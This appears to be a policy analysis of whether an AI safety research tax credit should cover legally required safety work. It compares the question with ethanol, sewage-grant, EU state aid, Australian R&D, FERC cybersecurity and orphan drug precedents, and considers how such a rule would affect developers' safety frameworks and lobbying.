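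The ethanol tax credit cost $5.4 billion in 2010, when the mandate required 12.95 billion gallons of renewable fuel. In a 2011 review of overlapping federal programmes, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that the mandate was high enough to guarantee a market for American ethanol without the credit. If Congress renewed the credit unchanged, its annual cost could reach $6.75 billion by 2015.

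GAO thought the ethanol credit had once been useful because it helped create a profitable industry when companies still had to pay for new refineries. By 2010, they had built most of the capacity they needed. Arbel expects an AI credit to prepare the way for mandates similarly. The ethanol credit is a warning to reconsider such a subsidy once a mandate covers the same activity, as Congress should have done with ethanol.

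#### How a credit can subsidise gasoline

De Gorter and Just (2007) argue in *The Law of Unintended Consequences* that when a mandate already determines how much ethanol companies use, a tax credit for ethanol becomes a subsidy for gasoline.

Suppose every gallon of fuel must contain 10% ethanol. Ethanol costs $2.50 a gallon and gasoline costs $2.00. The price of the mixture is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

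| Part of one gallon of fuel | Without the credit | With a 45-cent credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethanol (10%) | 25 cents | 20.5 cents |
| Gasoline (90%) | 180 cents | 180 cents |
| Total | 205 cents | 200.5 cents |

Competition leads companies to pass the saving on, so drivers pay 4.5 cents less per gallon and buy more fuel. If a 1% fall in price leads them to buy 0.2% more, a country that uses 140 billion gallons a year will use about 600 million more. Only a tenth of that increase, about 60 million gallons, is ethanol. The credit costs about $6.3 billion, so taxpayers spend roughly $100 for each additional gallon of ethanol.

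The result is worse if the mandate sets a fixed number of gallons, as the American law officially does. Companies then use the same amount of ethanol with or without the credit, so all 600 million additional gallons are gasoline. De Gorter and Just call the credit "pure waste" in this case, because it raises oil consumption, pollution and traffic without helping corn farmers or ethanol producers.

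Without a mandate, the same credit works as intended. Companies compete to buy ethanol until its price is 45 cents above that of gasoline, so producers get most of the money and make more ethanol. In De Gorter and Just's simple model of the American market, removing the credit cut ethanol production in 2006–07 to zero if there was no mandate, but hardly changed ethanol prices or production if there was a binding one.

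De Gorter and Just built the model to illustrate the theory, not to predict what would happen, and it relies on assumed responses to price. Their peer-reviewed article, *The Economics of a Blend Mandate for Biofuels* (2008), also concludes that adding a credit to a percentage mandate mainly subsidises fuel use.

De Gorter and Just also address the objection that companies may use more ethanol than the law requires, which would make the mandate look irrelevant. They reply that if Congress removed the credit, ethanol use would usually fall only to the mandated level. The credit therefore accounts for at most the ethanol used above that level. Likewise, a safety research tax credit would account for at most the safety tests companies run beyond the legal minimum.

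#### After the credit expired

The ethanol industry disputed GAO's findings. In MPR News' *Budget-cutting fever puts ethanol subsidies at risk* (2011), Matt Hartwig of the Renewable Fuels Association called the debate "awfully shortsighted" because it ignored billions of dollars in oil subsidies. His objection doesn't explain why companies needed a credit to do what the law required, though it may be a good argument for cutting oil subsidies.

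Earth Track's *US looks ahead after ethanol subsidy expires* raises a better objection. The corn and ethanol industries fought for years to keep the credit while the oil industry didn't, which suggests that ethanol producers were getting much of the benefit. They might have been in years when companies used more ethanol than the mandate required. Producers may also have wanted the credit as insurance in case Congress weakened the mandate. Even so, Earth Track didn't expect ethanol to lose much of its market after the credit expired, because the mandate remained.

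Congress let the credit expire at the end of 2011. Federal energy statistics show that American ethanol production fell from about 13.9 billion gallons in 2011 to 13.2 billion in 2012, but was above 14 billion by 2014. The 2012 fall coincided with lower exports and a severe drought that raised the price of corn. Domestic use was about 12.9 billion gallons in both 2011 and 2012.

This fits the view that the credit had become unnecessary, but it isn't a clean test of de Gorter and Just's theory. Oil cost around $100 a barrel, so companies might have kept buying ethanol even without a mandate. Most gasoline already contained close to 10% ethanol, the limit for most cars, so ethanol use couldn't have risen much. All these explanations suggest that the credit was buying very little extra ethanol by the end.

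Congress still took more than two years to act. GAO first reported in August 2009 that the credit was largely unneeded, but Congress renewed it for another year in December 2010. By GAO's figures, the credit cost a total of $11.1 billion in 2010 and 2011.

A tax credit would increase consumption much less in AI than in fuel. The ethanol credit in the example cuts the price of fuel by 2.2%, while a 25% credit on $40 million of required safety work would save the largest AI developers about 0.02% of revenue.

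### Grants for sewage treatment

The Clean Water Act of 1972 required cities to improve their sewage treatment to at least "secondary treatment", in which bacteria break down the waste, and offered them federal grants towards the cost. At first, the grants covered 75% of construction costs, three times the 25% rate in the AI proposals.

The usual reason for such grants is that a city's spending benefits people who live elsewhere. When a city treats its sewage, much of the benefit goes to towns downstream, which don't pay for the plant. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes this argument about public works in general, though it also warns that the federal share of the cost can be too high. Safety research can also benefit people who don't pay for it.

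The Clean Water Act grants cost $167 billion in 2020 dollars, according to *Rivers, lakes and revenue streams* (Flynn and Smith, 2022). *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (Keiser and Shapiro, 2019) associates the grants with $650 billion of spending, presumably because that figure also includes what cities added and the cost of running the plants.

#### Did the grants replace local spending?

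Economists have disagreed for 40 years about how much federal grants for sewage works displaced local spending. *Federal Aid Can Backfire, CBO Warns* (Laughlin 2002) reports an estimate that each grant dollar reduced other spending on sewage works by 67 cents. That estimate probably comes from *The Displacement of Local Spending for Pollution Control by Federal Construction Grants* (Jondrow and Levy 1984). Keiser and Shapiro found little displacement. Flynn and Smith's estimate falls in between, with each grant dollar raising total sewage investment by 45 cents.

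Suppose a city gets a $7.5 million grant towards a $10 million plant. The grant would add about $2.5 million of investment by the oldest estimate, $3.4 million by Flynn and Smith's, and close to the full $7.5 million by Keiser and Shapiro's.

Flynn and Smith's estimate seems the best guide, because they compared cities that received grants at different times to separate the effect of a grant from general trends in spending. In *Essays on Intergovernmental Grant Programs*, Flynn (2022) also re-examined Keiser and Shapiro's estimate and still concluded that the grants added relatively little. An average can mislead, partly because the effect depended on the size of the grant and on whether the city already met the treatment requirement.

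Cities that already complied with the law used the money they saved to lower water bills, which helped residents but didn't make rivers cleaner. Similarly, an AI developer that received a credit for tests it was already running could spend the savings on something other than safety.

#### Cleaner rivers where the law required upgrades

Keiser and Shapiro attribute part of the fall in water pollution between 1972 and 2001 to the grants. Using 50 million pollution readings from 240,000 sites, they found that the share of waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points over that period. The grants cost about $1.5 million for each mile of river made fishable for a year. The total value of homes near the rivers rose by less than the grants cost, though home values may not reflect every benefit.

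*A Watershed Moment* (Flynn and Marcus, 2021) found that after cities received grants, pollution fell only downstream of plants that the law required to upgrade. It also found that the grants raised average birth weight by eight grams. These results suggest that paying for legally required work can have benefits.

But those plants were subject to the law as well as receiving the money, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Flynn found that cities that still had to upgrade raised water bills when their grants were too small. Since these cities made up the shortfall themselves, some would presumably have paid for the whole upgrade eventually without a grant.

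Research by the economist Rhiannon Jerch, as described in Grow's *Natural Selections*, also suggests that the legal requirement made a difference. Local governments paid over 60% of the treatment costs, and some cities received no federal grants at all. Wastewater spending rose from 6% to nearly 20% of city budgets without cuts to other services. Over 20 years, water quality improved 18% more near cities that had to upgrade than near comparable cities, a bigger gain than Jerch would have expected if local governments had been free to decide.

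Most plausibly, the law made cities upgrade and the grants helped many of them do it sooner. Many cities missed the original 1977 deadline, and Congress postponed it, so earlier upgrades had some value. This is the best historical argument for paying for required work, but it holds only if the recipients would otherwise have been late.

Generous grants also brought problems. Laughlin reports CBO's warning that federal money can drive up construction costs and lead to bad management decisions. A city that pays only a quarter of the bill has little reason to look for a cheaper design. A 25% AI credit would carry less of this risk because the developer would still pay most of the cost.

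### How AI safety work differs

An official can inspect a filter at a factory, but most AI safety spending goes on salaries and computing time. The same engineer might spend the morning on a required test and the afternoon making the model more useful. Even for equipment, the certification guidelines for section 169 needed separate rules for facilities with several purposes, facilities that served both old and new plants, and facilities that made a profit. Similar rules for researchers would be much harder to check.

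It's also less clear who could certify the work. For diesel, the IRS could ask the EPA, which had written the rule, but for AI it would have to ask officials in California, New York or Brussels. There is precedent in Section 169, which relies on state agencies, but those agencies knew what equipment their own rules required. SB 53 doesn't require California's Office of Emergency Services to decide which tests a developer needed to run. If Congress copied the diesel credit's 60-day rule, claims could be approved by default when busy officials didn't answer in time.

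Pollution is also much easier to measure than catastrophic risk from AI. A laboratory can check whether diesel contains more than 15 parts per million of sulphur, which let Congress pay refiners only for fuel that met the standard. People had been testing river water all along, so researchers could tell decades later which sewage grants had made it cleaner. No comparable test measures the chance that a model will escape human control, so Congress could pay for AI safety work for 20 years and still not know whether the credit had helped.

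A large AI developer differs from a 1970s city, which couldn't move abroad or sell shares. A fine on a polluting city fell on the same residents who needed the new sewage plant, so grants made sense partly because the alternative was to punish people who might struggle to pay. A developer with $50 billion in revenue can pay for its required tests now, and if it doesn't, a fine falls mainly on its shareholders. The small refiners and the cities that still had to upgrade are better precedents for helping small AI companies, though European governments would have to reconcile any such help with the polluter-pays principle in EU state aid rules.

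## How do other subsidy schemes treat work that the law requires?

Most subsidy schemes that address legally required work exclude it, though several make exceptions for companies that comply early or do more than the minimum. The best-known American scheme that pays for required work is the orphan drug credit, which covers a quarter of the cost of the clinical trials a company must run before it can sell a drug for a rare disease. Congress wanted more of those drugs, so the credit can be worth its cost even though the trials are compulsory.

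| Scheme | Does required work qualify? | Does early compliance qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD polluter-pays recommendations | Generally no | Only as temporary aid during a transition |
| EU environmental aid guidelines | Generally no, if it only meets EU standards | Yes, if the company finishes at least 18 months ahead |
| Australian research incentive | Not as core research, but sometimes as supporting work | No special rule |
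| US utility cybersecurity incentive | No | Yes, until the standard takes effect |
| US orphan drug credit | Yes, for clinical trials | No special rule |

### The polluter-pays principle

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the polluter-pays principle in a 1972 recommendation. It says that polluters should pay for the measures the authorities require against their pollution. If they order a paper mill to clean its waste water, the mill pays for the equipment and can try to recover the money by charging more for paper.

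The OECD wanted prices to include the cost of preventing pollution, so that customers would buy fewer products that were dirty to make. It also worried about trade. If France paid for its mills' pollution-control equipment and West Germany didn't, French paper would be cheaper even if French mills were no better run. The OECD therefore recommended that governments not accompany environmental rules with subsidies that would cause "significant distortions in international trade and investment".

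A second, more specific recommendation, made in 1974, was that as a general rule governments should not help polluters pay for pollution control through "subsidies, tax advantages or other measures". A tax credit for required AI safety work would break this rule if we treated AI risk like pollution.

The 1974 recommendation allowed temporary aid for industries, regions or plants that would otherwise be in severe difficulty. Governments had to fix the length of the transition in advance, and the aid couldn't distort trade significantly. The conditions for new plants were to be even stricter, presumably because a company can plan for a rule it already knows about. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so most of what they test is like a new plant. A small company that was already selling hiring software when the EU adopted the AI Act has a better claim to transitional help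 than they do.

The OECD also accepted that aid for experimenting with new pollution-control technology could be compatible with the polluter-pays principle. This is similar to the distinction between voluntary research and required work. Under a similar rule for AI, a government could help pay to invent a better test of whether a model can escape human control, but the developer would pay to run the standard test before each release.

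The comparison with pollution is imperfect because a paper mill is certain to produce waste, while most AI models will never help anyone build a weapon. But the principle is about who pays for prevention, and an AI developer can include the cost of its tests in its prices, just as a mill can with the cost of preventing pollution.

The trade argument is weaker for frontier AI. A $10 million credit would hardly change the competition between companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. A credit would matter more to small providers. If one European country gave a hiring software company with €5 million in revenue a 25% credit on €200,000 of required work, the company would have a €50,000 advantage, or 1% of its revenue, over a rival in another country.

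The OECD's recommendations aren't legally binding, and the United States was a member throughout the decades when it gave tax relief for pollution-control equipment.

### EU state aid

The EU applies a similar principle more forcefully. Its treaties generally prohibit governments from giving selected companies financial help that distorts competition and trade, unless the European Commission approves the help or an exemption covers it. The Commission looks for, among other things, an "incentive effect", its term for additionality.

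Under the European Commission's 2022 guidelines on aid for climate, environmental protection and energy, aid that only covers the cost of adapting to EU standards has, in principle, "no incentive effect", because companies must meet the standards anyway. Aid can have an incentive effect when it supports work that goes beyond those standards.

A government may also pay towards early compliance with a standard the EU has adopted, if the company finishes the investment at least 18 months before the standard takes effect. Society gets the benefit sooner, and the company has done something the law didn't yet require. Without a minimum lead time, a company could collect aid for finishing a week before the deadline, even though it would have had to start the work long before then anyway.

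An older regulation, from 2014, allowed larger subsidies for companies that complied earlier. A small company could receive up to 20% of its extra costs if it finished more than three years early, and up to 15% if it finished one to three years early. The limits for large companies were 10% and 5%. A 25% credit would have exceeded all of these limits.

The 2022 guidelines are more lenient about national law. A company may receive aid for meeting a national standard that is stricter than the EU's, because the Commission doesn't want to discourage governments from going beyond EU rules. This makes little sense on a strict view of additionality, since a factory in Denmark has to obey Danish law as much as EU law. But the subsidy may make the stricter law easier to pass.

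#### What this means for the AI Act

The environmental guidelines don't cover AI, so a government that wanted to subsidise compliance with the AI Act couldn't rely on them directly. It would probably have to ask the Commission to approve the aid under the treaties. The Commission would have good reason to apply the same logic, because the AI Act is EU law and companies have to obey it with or without aid.

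That would rule out most aid for meeting the duties on general-purpose models, because those duties already apply. A government could still argue for aid towards tests that went beyond them. It would then have to show what Article 55 already requires of a developer, which is hard because the article refers to state-of-the-art methods.

Early compliance looks more promising for the high-risk duties because they don't apply yet. But if the Commission used the same 18-month rule, it would already be too late for most stand-alone systems. Their duties apply from December 2, 2027, so a company would have had to finish by June 2, 2026, before the EU had adopted the regulation that set the new date. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the cut-off would be February 2, 2027, less than two months from now. The Commission could choose a shorter lead time for software because companies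 can change it faster than they can change a factory.

Small companies are easier to subsidize, because a government may give a company up to €300,000 over three years without the Commission's approval. The EU treats sums that small as having no real effect on trade. On the estimates discussed earlier, a small provider would spend at most about €260,000 on compliance in its first year. A government could cover all of that, not just a quarter, as long as the company hadn't already received too much other aid of this kind. A $10 million credit for OpenAI or Google would be far over the limit.

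A government could also try to avoid state aid rules by opening its credit to every company. The rules cover only selective help, so EU countries can offer general research credits without asking permission. A credit for AI Act compliance would be harder to defend as general, because only companies with duties under the Act could use it.

### Australia's research incentive

Of the research tax schemes, Australia's R&D Tax Incentive most explicitly excludes work that the law requires. To claim it, a company must carry out at least one "core" activity, which is an experiment run to generate new knowledge and whose outcome nobody could have worked out from existing knowledge. Section 355-25 of the tax law, available on the legal database AustLII, lists activities that can never be core, including market research, management studies and "activities associated with complying with statutory requirements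 or standards".

The Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources, which runs the scheme, explained the exclusion in a consultation draft of its *R&D Tax Incentive Guide to Interpretation* (2020). The incentive exists to encourage research that a company "might not otherwise undertake". One of the department's examples is a mining company that studies how its site affects local plants and animals. The study may involve careful fieldwork, but it can't be core research because environmental law requires it.

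The department says the exclusion doesn't apply to research merely because a company has to conduct it in a regulated way. A clinical trial of a new drug can be core research, though the paperwork to get permission for the trial can't be. Regulators usually require trial results before they let a company sell a drug, so Australia subsidizes some of the most expensive required work in any industry, as long as the work is a real experiment.

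#### Supporting work

Australia also lets companies claim for "supporting" activities, and legally required work can qualify this way. The work must relate directly to a core activity, and the company's dominant purpose in doing it must be to support that activity. The department gives the example of routine tests that help a company evaluate an experiment. The company can claim for these tests even if it also sends the data to a regulator.

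The same $1 million biological weapons test could therefore get three different answers in Australia:

- If the developer runs an established test on a finished model to satisfy the authorities, the test doesn't qualify.
- If it is experimenting with a new way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and runs the test to see whether the method worked, the test can be supporting work.
- If existing tests can't answer the question and the developer runs experiments to create a better one, those experiments can be core research.

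This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it depends on the company's purpose, which outsiders can't observe. A developer that needs the test for both reasons will naturally tell the tax authorities that research came first. The department expects companies to keep records that support their claims, and a plan written before the test would be better evidence than an explanation written after it.

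#### Guidance on AI

The department published new guidance on AI in June 2026, according to the tax adviser Swanson Reed (2026). Claims for AI work had been increasing. In the guidance, the department warns companies that a technique doesn't qualify merely because it is new to them.

Routine testing is unlikely to count as core research under Australia's R&D Tax Incentive, Gliddon (2026) reports in *Govt issues guide on R&D Tax Incentive eligibility for AI-related work*. Such testing includes performance checks that use established tools to confirm that a model behaves as expected, and tests of whether a system works as intended when the company already knows what the result should be. Setting up logs and alerts is also unlikely to qualify. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, so a provider's work on them could be ineligible in Australia both because it is routine engineering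 and because it is done to comply with the law.

*Artificial intelligence-related activities and the R&D Tax Incentive*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives examples of companies building chatbots that look up answers in documents. A company that reads about existing products and picks one isn't doing core research. Reading about unproven ways to split up documents can be supporting work if the company does it to plan an experiment. The experiment can be core research if experts couldn't predict how those methods would perform on real data.

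By this standard, much frontier safety testing would have a strong claim to be research, because experts often can't predict whether a new model will deceive its developer or help with a weapon, and they don't agree on how to find out. Running the same set of questions on a developer's tenth model is closer to routine testing, though. The developer may not know what score the model will get, but doctors don't know the result of a routine blood test in advance either.

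#### The proposal to drop supporting work

In May 2026 the Australian government proposed to stop paying for supporting activities. The plan, set out in the Australian Taxation Office's *Tax Reform* (2026), would raise the offset for core research by 4.5 percentage points, with the changes starting on July 1, 2028. The government wants to target research with wider economic benefits and slow the growth in the scheme's cost. Tse (2026) reports in *Innovative business and R&D tax incentives bill pushed back for inquiry* that a bill with changes to the incentive reached parliament on October 27 and that the Senate referred it to a committee in November.

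Required work can now qualify as supporting work, but the change would end that. A company with turnover below A$20 million currently gets an offset 18.5 percentage points above its tax rate for both core and supporting work. If it spends A$1 million on legally required tests that support an experiment, the offset is worth A$185,000 more than an ordinary deduction. Under the proposal, those tests would earn nothing extra unless the company could persuade the department that they were part of the core experiment, in which case they would earn an extra A$230,000.

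So companies would have more reason to argue about where an experiment ends. Supporting work makes up just under a third of current claims, according to *RDTI or not RDTI* (Sinclair, 2026). In *The experiments continue*, the law firm Gadens calculates that the higher rate would make up for the loss only if supporting work is about 10% or less of a company's research spending. That seems too pessimistic, because companies could normally still deduct the spending that no longer qualified. Allowing for this, a small company would break even at about 20%, but the average claimant would still be worse off.

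### Cybersecurity at American electricity companies

The American scheme closest to a credit for voluntary AI safety work comes from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate electricity trade. In 2021 Congress told FERC to encourage electricity companies to invest in cybersecurity, and FERC responded with Order No. 893, *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023).

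Electricity companies already have to follow mandatory cybersecurity standards, so the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) faced the same problem as anyone designing a safety research credit when it decided which cybersecurity spending to subsidize. To qualify, spending must "materially improve" cybersecurity and be voluntary, so a company can't claim for anything that the standards or local, state or federal law require. In response to comments, FERC also excluded spending that companies had promised in order to get a merger approved or settle a legal dispute.

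A regulated electricity company normally passes its running costs on to customers without profit. Under the order, it can instead treat eligible cybersecurity costs as an investment, recover them over up to five years, and earn a return on the part it hasn't yet recovered. Customers pay for the subsidy through their electricity bills, so it costs taxpayers nothing.

#### How the regulator defines voluntary

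NERC, which writes the cybersecurity standards, warned that it could be difficult to tell what the standards require. They mostly set out the result a company must achieve and let the company choose the technology. A company might buy software that no standard mentions and then use it to comply with one.

Under FERC's rules, when a single product both meets a standard and goes beyond it, only the extra cost of going beyond it qualifies. If a $1 million system would satisfy the standard and the company buys a $1.6 million one, it can claim for $600,000. The company must also submit a senior person's statement that the spending is voluntary, which gives the regulator someone to hold responsible if it isn't.

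A footnote in the order makes the exclusion much narrower. A duty counts as a mandate only if it requires a specific outcome or a prescribed action. If a law imposes only a general duty on a company to improve its cybersecurity, a particular investment may still be voluntary.

Applied to AI, this reading would make a lot of the work that developers do to comply with the law eligible for the credit. Under SB 53, a test could count as voluntary until the developer promised in its framework to run it. Even the AI Act, which requires adversarial testing, doesn't specify how many testers to hire or for how long. A developer could plausibly claim the credit for most of its testing budget, even though the rule was meant to exclude required work.

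The regulator also tried to avoid paying for voluntary work that companies were already doing. A company can't claim for spending that began more than three months before its application, except for membership of programmes that share information about threats. A similar rule for AI would deny a frontier developer credit for voluntary tests it had already been running for three years, which a ban on claiming for legally required work would not do.

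#### Early compliance and expiry

A company can claim for meeting a new standard after the regulator approves it and before it becomes compulsory. *Why Haven't FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that a company that upgrades in January for a standard that takes effect in July can benefit for six months. Unlike the EU, the American regulator doesn't set a minimum lead time, but a company that complies just before the deadline gets almost nothing, which has a similar effect.

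State regulators in Maryland and Pennsylvania objected that companies would have a reason to delay new standards to collect the incentive for longer. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned electricity companies, wanted eligibility to end much earlier, when FERC ordered a new standard or someone formally requested one. FERC conceded that the people drafting a standard might ask for more time than they needed, but decided to rely on its power to reject an unreasonable timetable.

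Most support lasts up to five years and ends automatically if the investment becomes mandatory, according to FERC's summary of the rules. Congress could have saved billions of dollars with a similar rule for ethanol. In June 2025, FERC approved a standard on monitoring activity inside companies' networks, and the first compliance deadlines are in 2028. Such monitoring was one of only two kinds of investment that the order originally pre-approved, so companies covered by the standard will eventually lose support for it without a new law.

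#### Why nobody applied

The rules were carefully written, but Morgan Lewis found that no company had applied by late September 2024, almost 15 months after the order took effect.

The firm's main explanation is that the money was too little to be worth the effort. Suppose a company spends $3 million on eligible cybersecurity and recovers it in five equal annual instalments, while earning 10% a year on the amount not yet recovered. It would receive $900,000 on top of its costs, but most of that would only compensate it for waiting. If the company pays 8% a year to finance the spending, it gains $180,000 before legal fees.

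Legal fees could easily use up the rest, because a company has to file a request to change its prices to get the incentive, and its customers or state officials can contest that request. Morgan Lewis also blames the short list of pre-approved investments and the exclusion of companies that sell electricity at market prices. To apply, such a company would have to switch to prices based on its costs, which would require new accounting systems.

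The regulator originally proposed a more generous alternative that would have let companies earn an extra two percentage points of return on their cybersecurity investments, but dropped it to protect customers from higher bills. Michigan's regulator had argued that the financial risk of a cyberattack was already a much stronger incentive than the extra return. If that is right, the more generous scheme would have attracted applications mostly for work that companies were going to do anyway.

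The ban on required work probably contributed, though the firm doesn't list it among its explanations. If half of the $3 million had been required work, the company's gain would have fallen to $90,000 while its legal costs stayed about the same. Such costs would be less of a problem for a tax credit, because a company claims it on a return it has to file anyway. A 25% credit on $1.5 million of voluntary work would be worth $375,000.

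An unused incentive at least costs customers nothing, which is more than can be said for the ethanol credit.

### The orphan drug credit

In the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, Congress created a tax credit for testing drugs for rare diseases, now defined mainly as those that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. American law requires a company to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, which in practice means running clinical trials. The credit subsidizes those trials, so it would cover very little if it excluded all work that the law requires.

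The credit was originally worth 50% of the cost of the trials. In the 2017 tax law, Congress cut it to 25% from 2018 and reduced the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%. A company can deduct only the part of the cost that the credit doesn't cover, so both changes made trials more expensive:

| Treatment of $100 million of trials | Before 2018 | Since 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit | $50 million | $25 million |
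| Tax saved by deducting the rest | $17.5 million | $15.75 million |
| Cost left to the company | $32.5 million | $59.25 million |

The cost to a profitable company rose by about 80%, although it now also pays less tax on whatever the drug earns.

#### Why paying for required trials can work

The law requires trials only if a company wants to sell the drug. Suppose a company expects a drug for a rare disease to earn $85 million after all costs except the trials, which would cost $100 million. Ignoring other taxes, the company would lose $15 million, so it abandons the drug and runs no trials. With a 25% credit, the trials cost the company $75 million and it makes $10 million. The government pays $25 million, which leads to $100 million of trials and possibly a new treatment.

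The credit changes a company's decision to develop a drug only if the drug would lose money without the credit and make money with it. In this example, those are drugs that would otherwise lose less than $25 million. How much extra drug development the credit causes depends on how many drugs fall in that range.

The evidence suggests that quite a few did. In *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008), the economist Wesley Yin studied new clinical trials for rare diseases before and after the 1983 law. He found a significant and lasting increase for the more common of these diseases, but only a temporary one for the rarest. This fits the example, because a drug with very few potential customers loses money even if the government pays half the cost of testing it.

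Yin's results reflect the whole law, so it is hard to say how much the credit contributed. The law also gave companies seven years in which no competitor could sell the same drug for the same disease. For a drug that sells well, this may be worth more than the credit.

Later research is less favorable. Yin found in 2009 that some of the new research was on drugs for small groups of patients with common diseases. Some of these drugs were probably valuable, but companies may also have defined the groups narrowly to qualify. Simona Gamba, Laura Magazzini and Paolo Pertile concluded in 2021 that laws of this kind had mostly helped patients with the more common rare diseases.

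The effect of the 2017 cut is unclear. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young predicted in a 2015 study that abolishing the credit would reduce the number of new orphan drugs by a third, but a patients' organisation and the biotechnology industry's trade association had commissioned the study to defend the credit. Orphan drugs made up about half of the new drugs that American regulators approved each year from 2022 to 2024. But drugs often take a decade to develop, so companies had started work on many of these before the cut.

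### Is more AI development a comparable goal?

Like clinical trials, many AI duties are conditional. A company has to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules only if it wants to put a high-risk system on the market or use one. But the orphan drug credit, which Arbel cites as a model for a safety research credit, worked by making certain products more profitable to develop. A credit for required AI safety work would likewise pay companies to develop more AI, which isn't what Arbel or the other advocates of a safety research credit say they want.

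A credit for required safety work would have little effect on whether a developer builds a frontier model. Trials are one of the largest costs of a new drug, so a credit for a quarter of that cost can determine whether a company goes ahead. A $10 million credit would change a developer's decision about a multi-billion-dollar project only if the developer were almost evenly torn.

Congress also limited the orphan drug credit to products that companies were neglecting. In the decade before 1983, drug companies brought only about ten treatments for rare diseases to market. There is no similar shortage of general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all compete to build them, and the usual worry is that this competition leaves too little time for safety.

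Even a government that wants to subsidise faster AI progress has little reason to do so by covering compliance costs. The argument for subsidising progress is that AI could help to cure diseases and developers will capture only part of the benefit. But the AI Act imposes the heaviest duties on the systems that legislators considered most dangerous, so a credit for those duties would give the most help to the riskiest products and none to harmless, useful systems with no legal duties.

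The orphan drug credit has less of this problem, because a trial can stop a bad drug from reaching patients. If the drug fails, the public has paid for useful information and the company can't sell the drug. AI tests are less decisive. SB 53 doesn't prohibit a developer from releasing a model that does badly on them unless the developer's own framework forbids it, and METR's reviews suggest that even a long risk assessment may not reveal whether a model is safe.

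The comparison works better for specific AI products that people need but companies neglect. Suppose a small company wants to build software that diagnoses a rare disease from medical scans. It expects to earn €900,000 before paying €1 million for legally required tests and documents, so it drops the project. A 25% credit would turn the €100,000 loss into a €150,000 profit, and patients would get a tool that had gone through the full legal checks. The government would be subsidising medicine, and it could decide which diseases deserved the money, as Congress did in 1983.

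## How would the rule change what companies promise and lobby for?

If a safety research credit excludes required work, a developer loses the credit for a voluntary practice once the law requires it. Under SB 53, developers partly control when that happens, because the law obliges them to follow frameworks they write. The exclusion would therefore encourage vaguer frameworks. It would also give developers a reason to oppose new safety laws, though probably a weak one for the largest companies.

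### The price of a promise

Suppose a developer plans a $5 million test of whether its next model could escape human control. SB 53 doesn't require this test specifically, but the test becomes required work if the developer's framework commits the developer to running it on every new model. If the framework omits the test or says only that the developer "may" run it, the test remains voluntary research.

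| | Promised in the framework | Outside the framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the test | $5 million | $5 million |
| 25% credit, excluding required work | $0 | $1.25 million |
| Cost after the credit | $5 million | $3.75 million |
| Maximum SB 53 penalty for skipping the test | $1 million per violation | None |

The promise costs the developer $1.25 million per model, which is more than the largest penalty for a single violation. It would cost nothing extra if there were no credit, or if the credit also covered required work.

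The public may get the same test this year whether or not the law requires it. Without the requirement, though, the public loses the assurance that the developer will run the test next year, when a rival may be about to release a better model. Anthropic considers this assurance an important benefit of SB 53, because the law stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensifies.

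The exclusion could still lead to more testing than no credit would. If the developer thinks the test is worth $4 million, it won't pay $5 million for it, but it will pay $3.75 million after the credit. It would then run the test and keep it out of the framework.

A company with $50 billion in revenue would not redesign its safety programme to save $1.25 million, which is 0.0025% of that revenue. But changing "will" to "may" in a promise costs nothing, and the company's lawyers already have reasons to prefer "may". They will soon have another in Illinois, where the state's auditors will check whether developers comply with their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Every additional promise will give those auditors more to check.

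### How easily developers revise their promises

A developer could also remove a test already in its framework. It would have to publish and justify the change, but the text in AGORA doesn't require any official to approve it.

Developers have revised important promises for reasons unrelated to tax. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the company dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic also turned its promise to protect more capable models from theft by foreign governments into a recommendation for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports.

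Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to implement some of the later safeguards alone. Semafor reports that competition was also a reason. No safety research credit existed, so the episode shows only that a developer can withdraw a major promise when keeping it looks too burdensome. Anthropic's version history lists three further revisions by May 26, which makes four versions in 13 weeks.

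The old policy also had a flaw similar to the tax problem. According to Williams and Freund, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to do so. The tax cost of a promise would be tiny by comparison, but in both cases the company helps decide whether a rule that costs it money applies.

Developers could keep making public promises without losing the credit. Anthropic already keeps its voluntary policy separate from the framework for its legal duties, so a test it promised only in the voluntary policy would presumably still qualify. Its new Frontier Safety Roadmap would suit an exclusion for legally required work even better. The roadmap lists public goals, including "moonshot" research on information security, but Anthropic says they aren't "hard commitments". Tax officials could therefore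 see what the company had planned, though SB 53 wouldn't require any of it.

Disputes over ambiguous frameworks would also become harder to resolve. Reading its framework narrowly, as Fortune reported OpenAI did in its dispute with the Midas Project, already helps a developer avoid a penalty. If the credit excluded legally required work, the same reading would also earn the developer a credit for any safeguards it did put in place.

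### Reasons to oppose new laws

Suppose a careful developer spends $20 million a year on outside testing and its rival spends nothing. Congress is considering a bill that would require both to spend $20 million a year. The testing already qualifies for a 25% tax credit for voluntary research.

| | Careful developer pays | Rival pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No law | $15 million | $0 |
| Law passes, required work earns no credit | $20 million | $20 million |
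| Law passes, required work earns the credit | $15 million | $15 million |

Under the exclusion, the bill would cost the careful developer $5 million a year without changing anything it does. This is awkward because careful developers are the companies in the industry most likely to support such a law. In a letter supporting SB 53, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic said the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. Anthropic also warned that without the bill, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete.

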